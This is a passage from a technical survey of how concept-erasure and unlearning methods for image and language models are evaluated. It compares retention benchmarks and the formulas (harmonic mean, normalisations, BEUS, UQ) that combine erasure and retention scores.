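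*UnlearnCanvas* measures both same-kind and different-kind retention with a dataset of 20 kinds of object, each rendered in 60 styles. Its makers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on these images, erased one style or object at a time, and had a classifier label the results. *In-domain retain accuracy* is the share of correctly labelled images when the prompts name other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining 59 styles after one style is erased. *Cross-domain retain accuracy* is the same share for the other kind, in this case the objects. Some of the results, in percent, were:

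| Method | Erased | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | styles | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 |
| UCE | styles | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| EDiff | styles | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 |
| SalUn | styles | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| ESD | objects | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | objects | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| EDiff | objects | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| SalUn | objects | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

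ESD and UCE remove styles about equally well, but ESD retains far more. For EDiff, which fine-tunes the model for erasure and retention together, R after erasing objects is 0.94 when tested on other objects but 0.48 when tested on styles. FID would not have revealed such gaps. Averaged over style and object erasure, it was similar for ESD (65.55) and SalUn (61.05), a method that edits only the weights most relevant to the target. Yet after erasing objects, ESD produced the requested style in 44% of images, while SalUn did so in almost all.

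*UnlearnCanvas* concludes that cross-domain concepts are harder to keep than in-domain ones. Cross-domain accuracy is lower in 14 of the 18 comparisons across its nine methods, but the exceptions include ESD, SalUn and EDiff when they erase styles. Cross-domain concepts are therefore not a reliably easier or harder test.

The choice of retained concepts matters even more when the target is narrower. When the target was one object in one style, such as dogs painted like Van Gogh, ESD kept 84.4% accuracy on unrelated prompts. It kept 14.7% on the same object in other styles and 4.9% on other objects in the same style. All three figures describe the same edited models, and an evaluator could report any of them as retention. Retention also depends on when it is measured. In a test that erased six styles one after another, the average of UCE's two retain accuracies dropped from 81.4% to 29.4%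 when the second style was erased.

### Nearby concepts

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, presented at the ICCV conference, introduced EraseBench to test the concepts most likely to suffer. It has more than 100 concepts, related to their targets in four ways:

- objects that look similar, such as tigers and cheetahs when the target is cats;
- artists with similar styles, such as Cézanne when the target is Van Gogh;
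- members of the same category, such as guppies and koi when the target is goldfish;
- words that usually occur in pairs, such as "moon" when the target is "sun".

People first checked that existing models could draw each concept, so that an edit would not take the blame for an old weakness. Amara and colleagues then wrote at least ten prompts per concept with a language model, generated ten images from each and classified them with CLIP. They call the accuracy on nearby concepts "sensitivity", and higher is better. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent:

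| Model | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

On similar objects, the last four methods score within about two points of each other. On similar artists, MACE scores more than twice as high as Receler, which trains small add-on erasers. Receler's damage is even clearer on members of the same category, where the score falls from 92.1% to 36.7%.

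UCE made images worse, although it appears almost harmless by this measure. A detector that checks only whether a tiger is present counts a distorted tiger as a success. After UCE erased cats, a model trained on human feedback rated images of related concepts 72.4 for freedom from visual flaws, down from 87.7. Eleven people from the researchers' institution also compared 50 pairs of images of retained concepts. They preferred the unedited model's images to UCE's for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them, but saw less difference in how well the images matched their labels.

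The choice of detector can also change how the methods rank. Amara and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 to write questions about each prompt and answer them from the generated image. On questions about whether visually similar objects were present, the unedited model scored 89.0%, AdvUnlearn 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%. AdvUnlearn scored higher than UCE on this test but far lower when CLIP was the detector. However, the question test covered only four erased concepts.

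*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark, built from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. It combines each object with optional sizes, colours and materials, from "car" to "small red wooden car", giving 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total, with four images per prompt. When the target is cars, the edited model should lose every kind of car and keep everything else. Measured with CLIP, the unedited model produced 92% of the concepts that should be kept, while the six edited models produced between 53% (SPM) and 67% (UCE). Scoring with three vision-language models gave similar figures. Accuracy was lowest for the concepts closest to the target.

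Counting objects also misses misplaced attributes. Saha and colleagues used prompts that pair a target that has an attribute with a retained object, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". The attribute spread to the retained object in 35% of images from the unedited model and in 52% to 61% after erasure. An ordinary retention test would count a wooden bird as preserved because a bird is still in the image.

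### The entanglement limit

One remedy is to protect nearby concepts during the edit. When Amara and colleagues erased cats and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the list of concepts to preserve, the edit degraded those concepts less, but cats gradually reappeared. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that every method faces this trade-off because the network's representations of related concepts overlap.

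They take the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through the denoising process and average it into a single vector for each prompt. The vectors of all prompts that produce the target form the target's region. The *entanglement coefficient*, κ, is the share of this region, slightly enlarged, that also lies in the regions of other concepts. Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after the edit, and γ the average distance the edit moves the vectors of non-target prompts. The theorem states that

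γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where L is a constant explained below. If κ is above 0, perfect erasure (ε = 0) cannot leave all the other vectors where they were (γ = 0). The proof relies on three assumptions:

- If a prompt's vector moves by some distance, the probability that a concept appears changes by at most L times that distance.
- Successful erasure moves the vector of every target prompt by at least a certain minimum distance.
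- At least a share κ of non-target prompts have vectors in the overlap. Wang and colleagues state this assumption only in the full proof.

If a prompt reliably produced horses and now does so with a probability of at most ε, then by the first assumption its vector must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. The proof treats non-target vectors in the overlap as moving at least as far, and by the third assumption these make up at least a share κ of all non-target prompts. Multiplying this distance by κ gives the lower bound on the average movement of non-target vectors. With the estimates for horses, L = 0.174 and κ = 0.81, and with ε = 0.05, that average would have to be at least 4.4.

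The third assumption is plausible only when most of the retained concepts are close to the target. κ is a share of the *target's* region, but the proof requires a share of the *other concepts'* prompts. The experiments use a vocabulary of 65 concepts, in which horses have seven neighbours. Unless unrelated concepts such as teapots also fell in the overlap, it would contain at most the prompts for those seven, which are 11% of the 64 other concepts. The theorem also concerns vectors, not pictures. The first assumption limits how much a picture can change when its vector moves a given distance, but it does not require the picture to change at all, so whether donkeys disappear along with horses has to be tested experimentally.

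To measure this, Wang and colleagues define *neighbour preservation* (NP). If A(c) is the share of images classified as concept c when the prompt names c, then for a target with n neighbours

NP = (1/n) Σ A_edited(c) / A_unedited(c),

with the sum over the neighbours. A value of 1 means that the neighbours appear as often as before. *Control preservation* (CP) is the same average over three unrelated concepts, drawn from a short list that includes cactus, jellyfish and melon. Dividing by the unedited model's accuracy stops a concept that the model never drew well from counting against the edit.

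They erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 methods, one target at a time. The averages for six of the methods, in percent, were:

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | NP | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

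None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90 on unlearning accuracy and above 80 on NP, even though CPE and TRUST were designed to protect other concepts. The last two columns also show how much R depends on the concepts tested. CPE and AdvUnlearn did almost no damage to jellyfish and melons, but they reduced accuracy on the neighbours by more than a quarter.

The damage grew with the estimated κ, as expected from the theorem. After erasure with STEREO, NP fell steadily from 32.0 for castles (κ = 0.27) to 1.8 for dogs (κ = 0.89). But the five neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, so a model with dogs perfectly erased should be unable to draw any of them and should have an NP of 0. Under the rules of Saha and colleagues, all five would belong to the target. A picture of a kitten after cats are erased counts as a failed erasure in EraseBench but as successful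 retention here.

Correct erasure of subtypes may explain part of the trend. None of the castle's six neighbours is plainly a kind of castle, although a citadel or a keep comes close. One of the five neighbours for cats is a cat, four of the seven for horses are horses, four of the five for bears are bears, and all five for dogs are dogs. Ranking the targets by κ or by damage gives the same order, so the results for these five targets cannot distinguish harmful entanglement from correct erasure. The trend was much weaker for five further targets, including snakes, trees and cars, where NP averaged over four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate of κ also depends on the denoising step at which it is taken, and for castles it was 0.77 at an earlier step.

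Damage to neighbouring concepts that are not subtypes is better established. Images of donkeys and zebras visibly deteriorated when STEREO erased horses. ESD also caused selective damage on FLUX, a newer image generator, where it reduced NP to between 36 and 41 for dogs, cats and castles while CP stayed above 95.

### Retention in text

For language models, the TOFU benchmark combines nine measurements into one retention score, called *model utility*. It uses three sets of questions: those about the fictional authors the model should still remember, questions about real authors, and questions about general facts. On each set, the evaluator computes ROUGE-L recall, answer probability and a version of the truth ratio. For the real authors and general facts, the probability of the correct answer is taken relative to that of the wrong options. For the truth ratio, the evaluator uses 1 minus the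 ratio, or 0 if that is negative, so that higher is better for all nine parts. If the parts are m₁ to m₉, then

model utility = 9 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₉).

This harmonic mean drops sharply if any one part collapses. If eight parts score 0.8 and one scores 0.1, model utility is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.72. The three sets of questions roughly match the levels of testing for image models, which range from other concepts of the same kind to general knowledge.

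Damage within a part is easier to miss, because each part is itself an average over many questions. Suppose the edit removes 20 of the 200 fictional authors but also erases all of the model's knowledge of 9 of the remaining 180, perhaps because their biographies resemble those of the forgotten ones. If all nine parts were 0.80 before the edit, the three parts for the remaining fictional authors fall to 0.76, and model utility falls only to 0.79.

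General tests dilute local damage even more. The most common one, MMLU, has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Researchers who remove hazardous biology often use it to check that the rest of the model's knowledge is intact. Fewer than 200 of the questions are about virology, the subject such an edit is most likely to damage. If accuracy on those questions dropped from 50% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, the overall score would fall by about 0.3 points. With 14,000 questions and an accuracy of around 60%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so a reader who sees only the two overall scores could easily attribute the loss to chance. The virology accuracy alone would show the loss clearly, as would a separate test on the harmless biology closest to the removed material.

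## Putting different measurements on one scale

A typical test of an edited image model produces an attack success rate, where lower is better, a CLIP score, where higher is better, and an FID, which has no upper limit. Averaging these numbers directly gives a meaningless result. Suppose one edited model still produces the target in 80% of images and has a CLIP score of 31, while another produces it in 5% and has a CLIP score of 30. The averages are 55.5 and 17.5. The second edit is far better but has the lower average, and treating lower averages as better would count a higher CLIP score against a model.

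Counting the images *without* the target makes higher better for both measurements. The averages become 25.5 and 62.5, but the CLIP score hardly affects them. A ruined model such as UCE with 100 artists erased loses only about 12 points for retention, while a model that fails to erase its target can lose nearly 100.

Before taking a mean, evaluators therefore convert each measurement to a score between 0 and 1, with 1 as the best outcome. The bounds stop one measurement from swamping the other, and the harmonic mean, which many composite scores use, breaks down with negative numbers. A conversion usually leaves the order of the methods on a single measurement unchanged. What it sets is the exchange rate between the two sides, meaning how much retention a method can give up for a certain gain in erasure and still get the same composite score. The five common conversions also attach different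 meanings to 0 and 1:

| Conversion | Formula | What scores 0 | What scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting a share x | 1 − x | target in every output | target in no output |
| Dividing by the unedited model's value x₀ | x/x₀ | retained concepts never appear | they appear as often as before |
| Subtracting the chance level c | (x − c)/(1 − c) | guessing | every answer right |
| Compressing a distance d | 1/(1 + ln(1 + d)) | only an infinite distance | a distance of zero |
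| Standardising across methods | S((x − μ)/s) | nothing | nothing |

In the last row, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of x across the methods in the comparison, and S is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

### Starting from the unedited model

Inverting a measurement is enough when it is already a share and a good edit can reach the top of the scale. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network that generates a weight adjustment for each prompt, and used it to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping 100 others. A face detector recognised 0.46% of the erased celebrities and 86.35% of the others. Subtracting the first share from 1 gives an E of 0.995, and the second share is used directly as an R of 0.86. Their harmonic mean is 0.92.

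However, R could not reach 1 here. In the test by Lu and colleagues, whose protocol Wójcik and colleagues followed, R was only about 0.94 before any editing. Dividing by that value corrects for this and would raise the R of 0.86 to 0.92. Neighbour preservation, from the previous section, is corrected in the same way.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, apply the division to both sides. They study language models and use another language model as a judge, which grades each answer from 0 to 1. For a question from the forget set, they take the highest grade over several paraphrases, asked both on their own and after some examples from the retain set. For a question from the retain set, they take the average grade over the paraphrases. If F and K are the resulting grades for the forget set and the retain set, and F₀ and K₀ are the unedited model's grades, then

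forget quality = 1 − F/F₀,

retain degradation = 1 − K/K₀,

unlearning quality = forget quality − retain degradation,

with any negative result set to 0. Their reason for dividing is that the same final grade can mean different things. A forget grade of 0.2 is excellent if the unedited model had 0.9, but mediocre if it had 0.4. Forget quality is 0.78 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

The unedited model scores 0 by construction, so any positive score is an improvement on doing nothing. A score of 0 is harder to interpret, because very different models can receive it and only their separate values for forget quality and retain degradation distinguish them. On RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real public figures, Yüce and colleagues used DPO to train a 3.8-billion-parameter model to prefer refusals. Forget quality was 12.3% and retain degradation was 17.0%, so the difference was −4.7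 and the reported score was 0. A model that answered every question with gibberish would also score 0, with 100% on both measures.

The two parts also treat paraphrases differently. The forget part counts only the highest grade, so a single paraphrase that brings back a forgotten fact counts in full, while the retain part averages the grades, so a single paraphrase that makes the model fail on a retained fact lowers the average only slightly. This difference is reasonable because an attacker needs only one success. However, the subtraction gives equal weight to a point of forget quality and a point of retain degradation, even though they do not measure equally severe events.

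Dividing by the unedited model's value is also unreliable when that value is small. If the judge gave the unedited model a forget grade of only 0.10, a chance drop of 0.03 would look like 30% forgetting. The erasure proportion for nudity on the I2P prompts has the same weakness.

### Subtracting the chance level

On a test with four options per question, the natural bottom of the scale is the 25% expected from guessing. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, built this into a composite score called S-Unlearning. They removed hazardous knowledge from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with WMDP as the test of forgetting and MMLU as the test of retention. If R is the accuracy on MMLU, the corrected retention score is

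(R − 0.25)/0.75,

with anything outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. They correct the WMDP accuracy, U, in a similar way. Since lower is better there, the erasure score is presumably

1 − (U − 0.25)/0.75,

and S-Unlearning is the product of the two.

Suppose an unedited model has an accuracy of 65% on MMLU and 59% on WMDP, which are invented but plausible numbers. Without the correction, the product of its WMDP error rate and MMLU accuracy would be 0.41 × 0.65 = 0.27. A ruined model that guesses on both tests would get 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, which is not much lower. The correction reduces the ruined model's score to 0.

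In this hypothetical example, the unedited model scores 0.55 for erasure and 0.53 for retention, which multiply to 0.29. That equals the published S-Unlearning score of unedited Llama 3.1 8B. Atil and colleagues show the accuracies behind their scores only in a chart, but the explanation holds for any similar pair of accuracies. The chance correction sets the bottom of the scale at guessing and leaves the top at a perfect test result, so the unedited model gets its 0.55 for WMDP questions it could never answer. A perfect edit, which reduced WMDP to guessing and left MMLU untouched, would raise the combined score only from 0.29 to 0.53.

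Llama after the paper's new method and Mistral 7B after Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU, both scored 0.00. A product can only be this low if one of its factors is close to 0. The erasure score would be close to 0 only if the model did nearly perfectly on WMDP, which is not credible for a model trained to forget that material, so the retention score must be the one close to 0. If forgetting was complete, an MMLU accuracy above about 25.4% would have produced at least 0.01 after rounding. Both models were therefore guessing, or close to it, on general knowledge, and it is right that they score below the unedited models.

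The published scores are less helpful in the middle of the range. Llama scored 0.29 both before and after RMU. RMU may have changed very little, or it may have removed some hazardous knowledge but damaged general knowledge enough to offset the gain.

If the WMDP score works in the same way, moving out-of-range values to the nearer end gives a model with 10% accuracy the same full erasure score as one with 25%, although the lower accuracy is a sign of remaining knowledge.

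Combining the chance correction with a comparison to the unedited model removes the main difficulty. With U₀ and R₀ for the unedited model's accuracies, the two scores become

E = (U₀ − U)/(U₀ − 0.25) and R′ = (R − 0.25)/(R₀ − 0.25).

Now the unedited model has an E of 0, a model that guesses has an R′ of 0, and the ideal edit scores 1 on both. If an edit takes the imaginary model from 59% to 35% on WMDP and from 65% to 60% on MMLU, S-Unlearning is 0.40 and the product of the new scores is 0.62. The product is easier to interpret because 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect edit.

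### Compressing a distance: BEUS

FID is more awkward, since it can be arbitrarily large and has no chance level. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* proposes the Balanced Erasure Utility Score (BEUS) together with an erasure method called PARSE. BEUS is the harmonic mean of two parts:

erasure part = 1 − ASR/100,

FID part = 1/(1 + ln(1 + FID)).

According to the supplement, this design keeps the score between 0 and 1 and makes it rise whenever either the attack success rate (ASR) or the FID falls while the other stays the same. The logarithm is meant to keep the score sensitive over a wide range of FIDs, where a simpler formula such as 1/(1 + FID) would quickly approach 0. The harmonic mean is meant to penalise methods that do well on only one of the two measures.

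These properties are real, but they say little about the values that occur in practice. The paper erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked the edited models with UnlearnDiff, which optimises prompts to bring the target back. It displays BEUS as the size of bubbles in a chart, so the scores below come from putting its ASR and FID figures into the formula:

| Model | ASR (%) | FID | Erasure part | FID part | BEUS |
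|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.15 | 14.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| UCE | 70.86 | 14.55 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| ESD | 44.21 | 14.95 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| RACE | 32.17 | 20.38 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| STEREO | 5.41 | 16.71 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| PARSE | 5.41 | 14.24 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The FID part barely varies between models. It is 0.27 for the unedited model and 0.25 for RACE, a method that trains against adversarial prompts and has by far the worst FID in the table. It is also the lower of the two parts for every edited model, so it keeps the harmonic mean low. An edit that defeated every attack and left the FID at 14.23 would score 0.42, which is the practical maximum on a scale that nominally runs to 1. Even an FID part of 0.5 would require an FID of 1.72, far below the unedited model's.

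The logarithm does not help much at these values either. Near an FID of 14, one extra point lowers the FID part by 0.0047, compared with 0.0043 for 1/(1 + FID). The difference becomes substantial only for much worse images.

FID still influences BEUS, because the harmonic mean is very sensitive to small changes in its lower part. A model with an ASR of 0 and RACE's FID of 20.38 would score 0.395, as would a model with an ASR of 25% and the unedited model's FID. Six points of FID therefore affect the score as much as 25 points of ASR. The paper does not justify this rate, which results from combining the two formulas.

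Severe damage, on the other hand, lowers BEUS too little. The UCE model with 100 artists erased had an FID of 77.72. If no attack on such a model succeeded, its BEUS would be 0.31, higher than the 0.28 in the table for a UCE model whose images were almost as good as before erasure.

Dividing the unedited model's FID by the edited model's and capping the result at 1 would avoid most of these problems. RACE would then get 0.70 for retention, STEREO 0.85, and a perfect edit 1. The collapsed model would get 0.18, and its harmonic mean would be about 0.31 out of a possible 1. The harmonic mean would be 0.45 for UCE in the table and 0.30 for the unedited model. This version would still have FID's faults.

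There is also some doubt about how the published scores were computed. According to one passage of the supplement, the utility side combines FID with CLIP score and two further image measures, which do not appear in the formula, but the passage does not explain how they are combined. The supplement also lists BEUS gains of 0.40 to 0.80 from adding a trained search component to PARSE. Gains of that size are impossible on a scale from 0 to 1 with a ceiling near 0.42, so they must be on some other scale.

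### Standardising across the methods compared

The last conversion uses no fixed reference point at all. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, introduced a score called Unlearn & Quality, or UQ, and Wójcik and colleagues adopted it for one of their tests. (The unlearning quality of Yüce and colleagues has the same abbreviation but is unrelated.) If A is the classifier's accuracy on the erased objects and C is the CLIP score on ordinary captions, then the two parts are

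S((μA − A)/sA) and S((C − μC)/sC), with S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

UQ is the harmonic mean of two parts, multiplied by 100. Each part scores a method by how many standard deviations better or worse it is than the average method. An average result scores 0.5, a result one standard deviation better scores 0.73, and a result one standard deviation worse scores 0.27.

This solves the problem of the narrow CLIP range, because a typical difference between methods now counts equally on both sides. But the score of a method depends on which other methods are in the table. Take two invented methods. After method P, the classifier still recognises 10% of the erased objects, and the CLIP score is 30.5. Method Q leaves only 4% recognisable, with a CLIP score of 30.0. If they are the only two methods, each is one standard deviation better on one side and one worse on the other, so they tie at 39. This happens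 with any two methods that trade one side against the other, whatever the numbers. A third method breaks the tie:

| Third method | UQ of P | UQ of Q |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39 | 39 |
| one that hardly erases (80% recognised, CLIP score 31.0) | 57 | 34 |
| one that ruins the model (5% recognised, CLIP score 22.0) | 31 | 68 |

Including the method that hardly erases widens the range of accuracies, so the gap between 10% and 4% counts for little and P wins on its CLIP score. Including the method that ruins the model widens the range of CLIP scores instead, so the half-point gap between P and Q counts for almost nothing and Q wins clearly, even though the measurements for P and Q are the same in both cases.

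Two papers rank the erasure methods UCE and RECE in opposite orders from the same measurements. Both papers report on removing ten kinds of object at once. RECE repeats UCE's calculation to catch what the first pass missed. Apart from rounding, both papers report 8.5% accuracy and a CLIP score of 29.45 for UCE, and 4.9% and 29.27 for RECE. UCE has the higher UQ in Deng and colleagues' paper (37.23, against 32.60 for RECE), but RECE has the higher UQ in Wójcik and colleagues' paper (67.27, against 66.83 for UCE), where both scores are roughly twice as high.

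The difference comes from how spread out the scores are in each table. In the table by Deng and colleagues, one standard deviation is about 33 points of accuracy or 0.75 points of CLIP score, so one point of CLIP score counts as much as 44 points of accuracy before the squeezing function is applied. In the table by Wójcik and colleagues, several methods damaged the model badly and the CLIP scores are much more spread out, so one point of CLIP score counts as much as only about 11 points of accuracy. The rate of 44 is high enough to produce odd results. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, MACE left 78.5% of the erased objects recognisable, but its UQ of 35.07 is higher than RECE's because its CLIP score was 1.75 points higher.

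Even the choice of rows to include can change the ranking. Deng and colleagues' published scores can be reproduced exactly if the mean and standard deviation include the unedited model, while those of Wójcik and colleagues can be reproduced if it is left out. The second table also includes ESD-u, which reduced accuracy on the erased objects to zero but also lowered the CLIP score to 22.52. Recalculating the scores from the published figures without that row gives 66.9 for UCE and 66.8 for RECE, which puts UCE ahead again.

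## Formulas that join erasure and retention

Once both scores run from 0 to 1, an evaluator must still choose a formula to combine them. Many composite scores use the harmonic mean, because a model that fails badly at either removal or retention cannot score well on it. The formula also determines how much lost retention a gain in erasure can offset, and few papers explain why they accept that trade-off.

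### Six formulas, four rankings

The usual formulas are:

| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (E + R)/2 |
| Geometric mean | √(E·R) |
| Harmonic mean, H | 2/(1/E + 1/R) = 2ER/(E + R) |
| Product | E·R |
| Difference | R − (1 − E) = E + R − 1 |
| Minimum | the smaller of E and R |

The unlearning quality of Yüce and colleagues is the share of images that correctly show retained concepts minus the share that still show the target. S-Unlearning is a product, and EraseEval, a protocol for evaluating erased image models, uses a geometric mean.

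The difference equals twice the arithmetic mean minus 1, so these two always rank methods in the same order. The product is the square of the geometric mean, so those two also give the same ranking. That leaves at most four different rankings. For two unequal scores above 0, the minimum is always lower than the three means, which increase from harmonic to geometric to arithmetic.

The next table applies all six formulas to the test by Lu and colleagues with 100 erased and 100 kept celebrities. The accuracies and harmonic means come from their paper. The other values, in percent, are calculated from those accuracies, and the all-blank model is hypothetical.

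| | Unedited | All-blank | MACE without add-on modules | MACE with modules merged by a weighted sum | Finished MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3.5 | 100.0 | 32.2 | 99.9 | 95.7 |
| R | 93.9 | 0.0 | 85.1 | 32.2 | 84.6 |
| Arithmetic mean | 48.7 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 66.0 | 90.1 |
| Geometric mean | 18.2 | 0.0 | 52.3 | 56.7 | 90.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 6.8 | 0.0 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 89.8 |
| Product | 3.3 | 0.0 | 27.4 | 32.1 | 80.9 |
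| Difference | −2.6 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 80.3 |
| Minimum | 3.5 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 84.6 |

The arithmetic mean gives about 50 both to a model that erases nothing and to one that draws nothing. The difference scale ranks models the same way but gives these two −2.6 and 0. An arithmetic mean of 50 is therefore roughly the baseline for useless models, not half a success. More seriously, the version of MACE with the weighted sum scores 66.0 even though it lost about two thirds of the people it should have kept.

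The minimum gives the two unfinished versions of MACE the same score, although one fails at erasing and the other at keeping. It depends only on the worse of the two measurements, so it would not change if either version improved where it was already strong.

### How the harmonic mean treats a low score

The harmonic mean can never exceed twice the smaller score. To prove this, suppose E is the smaller one and write

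H = 2E × R/(E + R).

The fraction on the right is at most 1, so H is at most 2E. Since R cannot exceed 1, H also has a tighter limit of 2E/(1 + E). When E is 0.10, H is only 0.18 even with perfect retention, while the geometric mean is 0.32 and the arithmetic mean is 0.55.

The harmonic mean is also the arithmetic mean minus a penalty for imbalance:

H = (E + R)/2 − (E − R)²/[2(E + R)].

The penalty grows with the square of the gap between the scores. It is a negligible 0.0004 for scores of 0.92 and 0.88, but 0.15 for scores of 0.90 and 0.30.

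How much H gains from a small improvement in erasure follows from differentiating 2ER/(E + R) with respect to E:

dH/dE = [2R(E + R) − 2ER]/(E + R)² = 2R²/(E + R)².

By symmetry, dH/dR = 2E²/(E + R)². When the scores are equal, both derivatives are 0.5, as for the arithmetic mean. When E is 0.90 and R is 0.30, dH/dE is 0.125 and dH/dR is 1.125, so one point of retention raises H as much as nine points of erasure. In general, one point of retention raises H as much as (E/R)² points of erasure. The corresponding ratio is E/R for the geometric mean and 1 for the arithmetic mean, while the minimum depends only on the lower score.

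### From search engines to erased models

Search engine researchers used the harmonic mean to combine precision and recall decades before anyone edited a diffusion model. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that are returned. Stanford NLP's online textbook explains the choice of mean with the example of an engine that returns every document. Its recall is always 100%, so the arithmetic mean of its two scores is at least 50%. If only one document in 10,000 is relevant, the harmonic mean is 0.02%. An unedited model is similar to this engine because it gets a high retention score without erasing anything.

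*Information retrieval*, a 1979 textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen, derives the formula from assumptions about a user. The central assumption is that returns diminish: somebody may give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but will not give up another unit of precision for a further unit of recall. A weighted harmonic mean behaves in this way. With P for precision, R here for recall and α for the weight on precision, it is

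F = 1/[α/P + (1 − α)/R], with α = 1/(β² + 1).

The user chooses β, the importance of recall relative to precision. The book states that equal gains in precision and recall are worth the same when P/R = β, but its formula gives R/P = β. With β = 1, precision and recall count equally and F is their ordinary harmonic mean.

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) reports that the formula spread to other fields after a 1992 conference on extracting information from text adopted it. It also reports that the formula got the name "F-measure" by accident, when somebody mistook a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book for this one.

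One justification for the F-measure, that it measures the overlap between the documents returned and the relevant documents, does not carry over to erasure. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of relevant documents returned, so their harmonic mean is twice that number divided by the sum of the number of documents returned and the number of relevant documents. E and R come from separate sets of outputs and share no numerator, so their harmonic mean does not measure overlap. The remaining justification for using it is the argument from diminishing returns.

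Knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a language model, provides a closer precedent. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the editing method ROME and tested it by inserting false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. *Efficacy* is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new fact a higher probability than the old one. *Paraphrase* is the same share for reworded prompts. *Neighbourhood* is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still prefers the true fact. The composite score is the harmonic mean of all three. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the results were as follows, with the arithmetic means recalculated:

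| Editing method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 39.3 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 69.0 | 25.5 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 92.6 | 91.5 |

Fine-tuning inserted nearly every fact but also applied it to other subjects, so the model got about nine in ten neighbouring prompts wrong. Fine-tuning scores slightly higher than MEND (which uses a trained network to predict the weight changes) on the arithmetic mean, but far lower on the harmonic mean, where it is barely above the unedited model.

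In 2024, MACE applied the same structure to image models. For objects, Lu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of three scores: erasure when the prompt names the target, erasure when it uses a synonym, and retention of other objects. For celebrities, they omit the synonym score because synonyms for people are rare and imprecise.

Papers from 2026 still use the harmonic mean. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare OCE, its method of rotating cross-attention weights, with seven others. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an "overall" score for a language model with 1 billion parameters after it has forgotten some of TOFU's fictional authors. The overall scores match the harmonic mean of the memorization, utility and privacy scores. For example, UCE's scores of 0.901, 0.951 and 0.418 give the published 0.659. *Don't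 Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) combines efficacy, specificity and the coherence of the model's text, after correcting multiple-choice accuracies for guessing and dividing by the unedited model's results.

### When the choice of mean changes the order

In the celebrity test by Sun and colleagues, the choice of mean makes no difference at the top and a large difference further down. They also erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested 100 others. The arithmetic means are again a recalculation, and all figures are percentages:

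| Model | E | R | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCE | 96.6 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SPEED | 94.8 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| MACE | 92.0 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| RECE | 100.0 | 21.8 | 60.9 | 35.8 |
| UCE | 41.3 | 76.8 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Concept ablation | 99.2 | 11.1 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| ESD | 81.2 | 24.2 | 52.7 | 37.2 |
| Unedited | 0.8 | 97.5 | 49.2 | 1.6 |
| FMN | 48.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 |

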